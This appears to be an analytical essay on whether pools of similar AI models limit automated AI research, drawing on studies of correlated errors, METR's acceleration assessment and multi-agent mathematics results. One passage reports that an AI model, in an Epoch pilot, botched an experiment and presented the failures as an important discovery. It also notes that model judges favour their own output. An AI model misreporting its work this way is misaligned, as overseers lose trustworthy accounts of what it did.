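*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on open-ended requests, which have many good answers. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 100 requests, using settings that allow a lot of randomness. They then scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or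 "time is a weaver".

These scores somewhat overstate the problem, since any two answers to the same request share a subject. Whether models make the same mistakes matters more for a research pool. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

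Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so a fair measure has to allow for accuracy. Goel and colleagues (2025) built one for *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They should both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), for a total of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is 0.42. A κ of zero would mean that their errors are unrelated, and a κ of 1 that they always agree. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.)

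Both papers found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even for models with different architectures and developers.

Statistics offers a partial explanation. The average squared error of a trained network has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that networks share when they train on different samples of the same kind of data. Variance is how much they differ from one another. Several groups have found since 2020 that variance first rises and then falls as networks get larger. In an invented example that ignores noise, small networks have a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 6, for a total error of 10, while large ones have a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 0.5, for a total of 2.5. Averaging two networks helps less when they are large, cutting the error by only 10%, to 2.25, compared with 30%, to 7, for the small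 ones.

Faulty tests could also explain some of the rise in shared errors. If the answer key is wrong on three questions in 100, it accounts for at most three of the 40 errors a weak model makes. But it may account for three of the five errors a strong model makes, and other strong models will be marked wrong on the same three questions for giving the same answers. These measurements also come from models that have since been replaced, so new tests are needed to show whether they apply to the models of late 2026.

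### Does similarity hold research back?

The most direct evidence comes from *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss and colleagues, 2025), which measured how varied agents' ideas were when they worked on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions. Agents with more varied ideas tended to do better. Because this could be explained by stronger models both knowing more methods and carrying them out better, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they deliberately changed how varied the ideas were. More variety led to better results.

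This is good evidence that diverse ideas help an agent search. We can learn little from it about whether the agents need different weights or training data, because the experiment varied only the ideas. Competitions of this kind also mostly reward choosing well among known methods rather than inventing new ones, so an agent that considers four known methods will usually beat one that considers the same method four times.

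Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a much larger project, in which 936 agents worked for 12 weeks in laboratories run by people. The people set broad themes, and the agents chose their own hypotheses, ran experiments, exchanged 9,500 messages and produced 936 studies. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' studies scored higher on rigor and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human preprints.

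The agents covered about as wide a range of topics as people did, but their ideas were not diverse. Left to themselves, they tended to study small open models and slight variations on existing tests. If the 20% rate holds for all 936 studies, about 187 of them contain something new, roughly as many as 210 human papers would. A large enough pool of agents could make up for a low rate by producing more studies, but only if its new ideas differed from one another, which the 20% figure doesn't measure.

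Similarity among the agents may not be the cause of the low rate either. A varied group of models might also have produced timid research if they had all learned to prefer safe projects. The study compared agents with people, but it would have needed a second society of more varied agents to separate the two explanations.

Tests by Epoch AI point to a weakness at the same stage of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a human paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

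That comparison sets a high bar for the agents, because people tried many other methods that never made it to publication. It also uses only one published method, and the 15% could be quite different for another.

Epoch also tests models on its own everyday work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models met an average of 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet. They came up with promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the failures as an important discovery about those models.

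Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none reached the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, habits that would likely make a pool of copies stall. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on this work, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with the same overall ability can therefore have different strengths, which a mixed pool needs.

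### When the judges are alike too

Someone must also choose among a pool's ideas, and similarity can harm that choice even if the ideas are varied. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

Suppose a familiar idea is worth 6 points and an unfamiliar one 7, but the judge adds 2 points for familiarity. The pool will discard the better idea every time, and adding copies of the same judge won't change that. A varied pool with one biased judge could therefore end up as narrow as a uniform one.

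The society of 936 agents had a similar problem with its reviewers. Agents that judged a study by its text alone overlooked errors in the code and often overstated null results. Running the code revealed flaws that they had missed. An outside check like this doesn't depend on the models' preferences, but it can only show whether a result is correct. Chen and colleagues make this distinction about the human role in AI research. Better tests could take over the checking involved in choosing a direction, but someone first has to decide what is worth testing.

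### Where the ideas come from at OpenAI

People still make most of those decisions at the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

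*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth at least 16. Yet staff said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas. In pretraining, some said they had developed ideas together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

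OpenAI's agents may be close copies of one another, but each works for a researcher with a particular background and set of hunches, so the pool isn't fully homogeneous. If 100 researchers each direct ten copies, their work starts from up to 100 different points of view. A fully automated laboratory would need another source of that variety.

### Is progress speeding up?

The best public evidence shows that progress at Anthropic has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If similar AI systems quickly ran out of ideas, the companies that use them most might already be slowing down.

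Most of the published evidence comes from a capability index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how much the result depends on the analysis. The last row below uses iXBT's figures for OpenAI, which tracks its progress with a similar index of its own.

| Comparison | Current pace relative to earlier pace |
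|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment of Anthropic | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| OpenAI since August 2025, against Epoch's estimate since late 2024 | 1.2 |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The OpenAI figure isn't directly comparable, because its baseline period already included some rapid progress.

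The index includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, and these rule out a single jump in the spring of 2026 with no lasting change in pace. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that explanation.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI would have raised it by about 0.8 times the old pace, and other changes by about 0.2 times. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before, but it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

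One such cause could be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. As an invented example, if they improve 2.5 times as fast and arrived halfway through METR's baseline period, the average pace in that period would be 1.75 times the old pace. The pace afterwards would be 2.5 times the old pace, or about 1.4 times the baseline average. In this example, a good part of the measured acceleration would appear even if AI did no research.

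### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he thinks publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it, and so increase the risks that worry METR.

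His reason is fair, but outsiders have to take METR's word on the points that matter most here. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, and no strong sign of diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind these conclusions. METR adds that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and that it may have missed some.

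In its statements to investors, Anthropic agrees with METR on the direction. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy: the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold.

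The amended filing bases this on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones, so it is partly a forecast. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR looks further back and finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it.

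### Why twelve times the productivity gives twice the progress

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes the opposing side in *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI helps build better AI, but expects losses in the process to keep the gains from compounding into an explosion.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. Yet the company's progress had only about doubled. Informal polls are a poor way to measure productivity, and people may count work that they would never have bothered to do by hand. But if the estimate of 12 times is roughly right, most of the extra work isn't leading to faster progress.

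Duplication could explain the loss. In Jones's equation, 12 times as much research labor doubles the pace of progress if the duplication exponent, λ, is about 0.28 (12^0.28 ≈ 2). That is far below the 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden assume, but one might expect such a value if copies of one model kept having the same ideas.

A shortage of compute for experiments could explain it equally well. If compute is fixed, and labor and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, then 12 times the labor multiplies the pace by 1.85 (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)), even if no two agents repeat each other's work.

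The two explanations give different predictions for the next doubling of productivity.

| Productivity | Pace if duplication is the cause | Pace if compute is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| 12 times | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| 24 times | 2.43 | 1.92 |

At 12 times the productivity, no benchmark index is precise enough to distinguish a pace of 2.00 from one of 1.85. At 24 times, a careful study might detect the gap. METR did not find a compute bottleneck, which is some evidence against the second explanation, but both explanations are simplified and could be partly true. Neither fits a pool that has run into a shared blind spot, where the pace would fall no matter how much work the agents did.

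Lambert's losses also don't rule out acceleration. In the first explanation, each doubling of productivity still speeds up progress by 21%. An explosion depends on whether the resulting advances raise productivity again faster than new improvements become harder to find. The rise from 6 to 12 within a few months suggests that productivity was still growing quickly in late 2026, but this is weak evidence because it rests on self-reports.

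### What 10,000 agents did in mathematics

The clearest examples of major discoveries by large groups of AI agents are in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

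OpenAI's agents presumably ran on one model or a few closely related ones. If so, a pool can make a breakthrough without many separately trained models. Proof checking suits such a pool especially well, because 9,999 agents can fail harmlessly as long as the checker identifies the one that succeeds.

The origin of the decisive idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute is mostly about credit, but it also matters for self-improvement, because it leaves unclear whether the agents found the right direction themselves or only carried out an enormous search after someone pointed them in that direction.

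Famous successes also say nothing about the problems that a pool can't solve. OpenAI gave a better idea of these in October, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. (OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.)

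The other 91% could be problems that the model would solve with more attempts, problems in its blind spots, or problems beyond any current system. One prompt per problem isn't enough to tell these apart. If OpenAI ran 1,000 more attempts on each unsolved problem, the first group would shrink. If a different model of similar strength then solved some of the remaining problems, that would reveal some of the first model's blind spots.

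The abilities of rival companies' models may overlap a lot. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, written by their separately developed models, that VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic calculations that had been open since the late 1970s. A second proof of a theorem adds much less than a proof of a different one, so most of the second company's effort on this problem produced no new discovery. But a single case can't show how much the models' abilities overlap in general, because each company chooses which problems to attempt and may rush to release a result when a competitor announces one.

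### Too much changed at once

None of these results isolates the effect of similarity, because almost everything inside the leading companies has been changing together.

OpenAI's researchers gave their agents more work, and probably different work, as the agents improved, so even the rise from 23% to 46% partly reflects a new mix of tasks. Companies also hired more people, and their staff still chose most of the research directions. If a person has a good idea and a thousand copies of an AI system use it, the result will look like fast progress by a uniform pool, even though the idea came from outside the pool.

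METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but compute was still growing at its usual rate. That growth could have hidden a shortage of new ideas, since larger training runs improve models even when the methods stay the same.

AI companies kept getting new data from users, experts and experiments, and they could read their competitors' papers. The AI industry is a mixed pool whose members share part of what they learn. We therefore can't infer from Anthropic's rapid progress how a pool of only Claude models would do if cut off from everyone else's ideas.

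METR's estimate of AI's contribution compares research with AI to research without it, so it doesn't show whether a more varied set of models would have helped more. Suppose that Anthropic, using closely related models, works at 2.0 times its old pace, and would have worked at 1.2 times that pace without AI. A more varied set of equally good models might have raised the 2.0 to 2.3, or might have held it to 1.7 because improvements took longer to transfer. Either possibility is compatible with what METR measured.

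The research literature offers little evidence about fully automated loops. Nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed study improvement toward a fixed goal, with a person still checking the results. Chen and colleagues also warn that outsiders know what happens inside the leading companies only from what those companies publish. In the fastest self-improvement recorded so far, people chose the questions, and nobody has measured how long a pool of similar systems could keep up that pace by itself.
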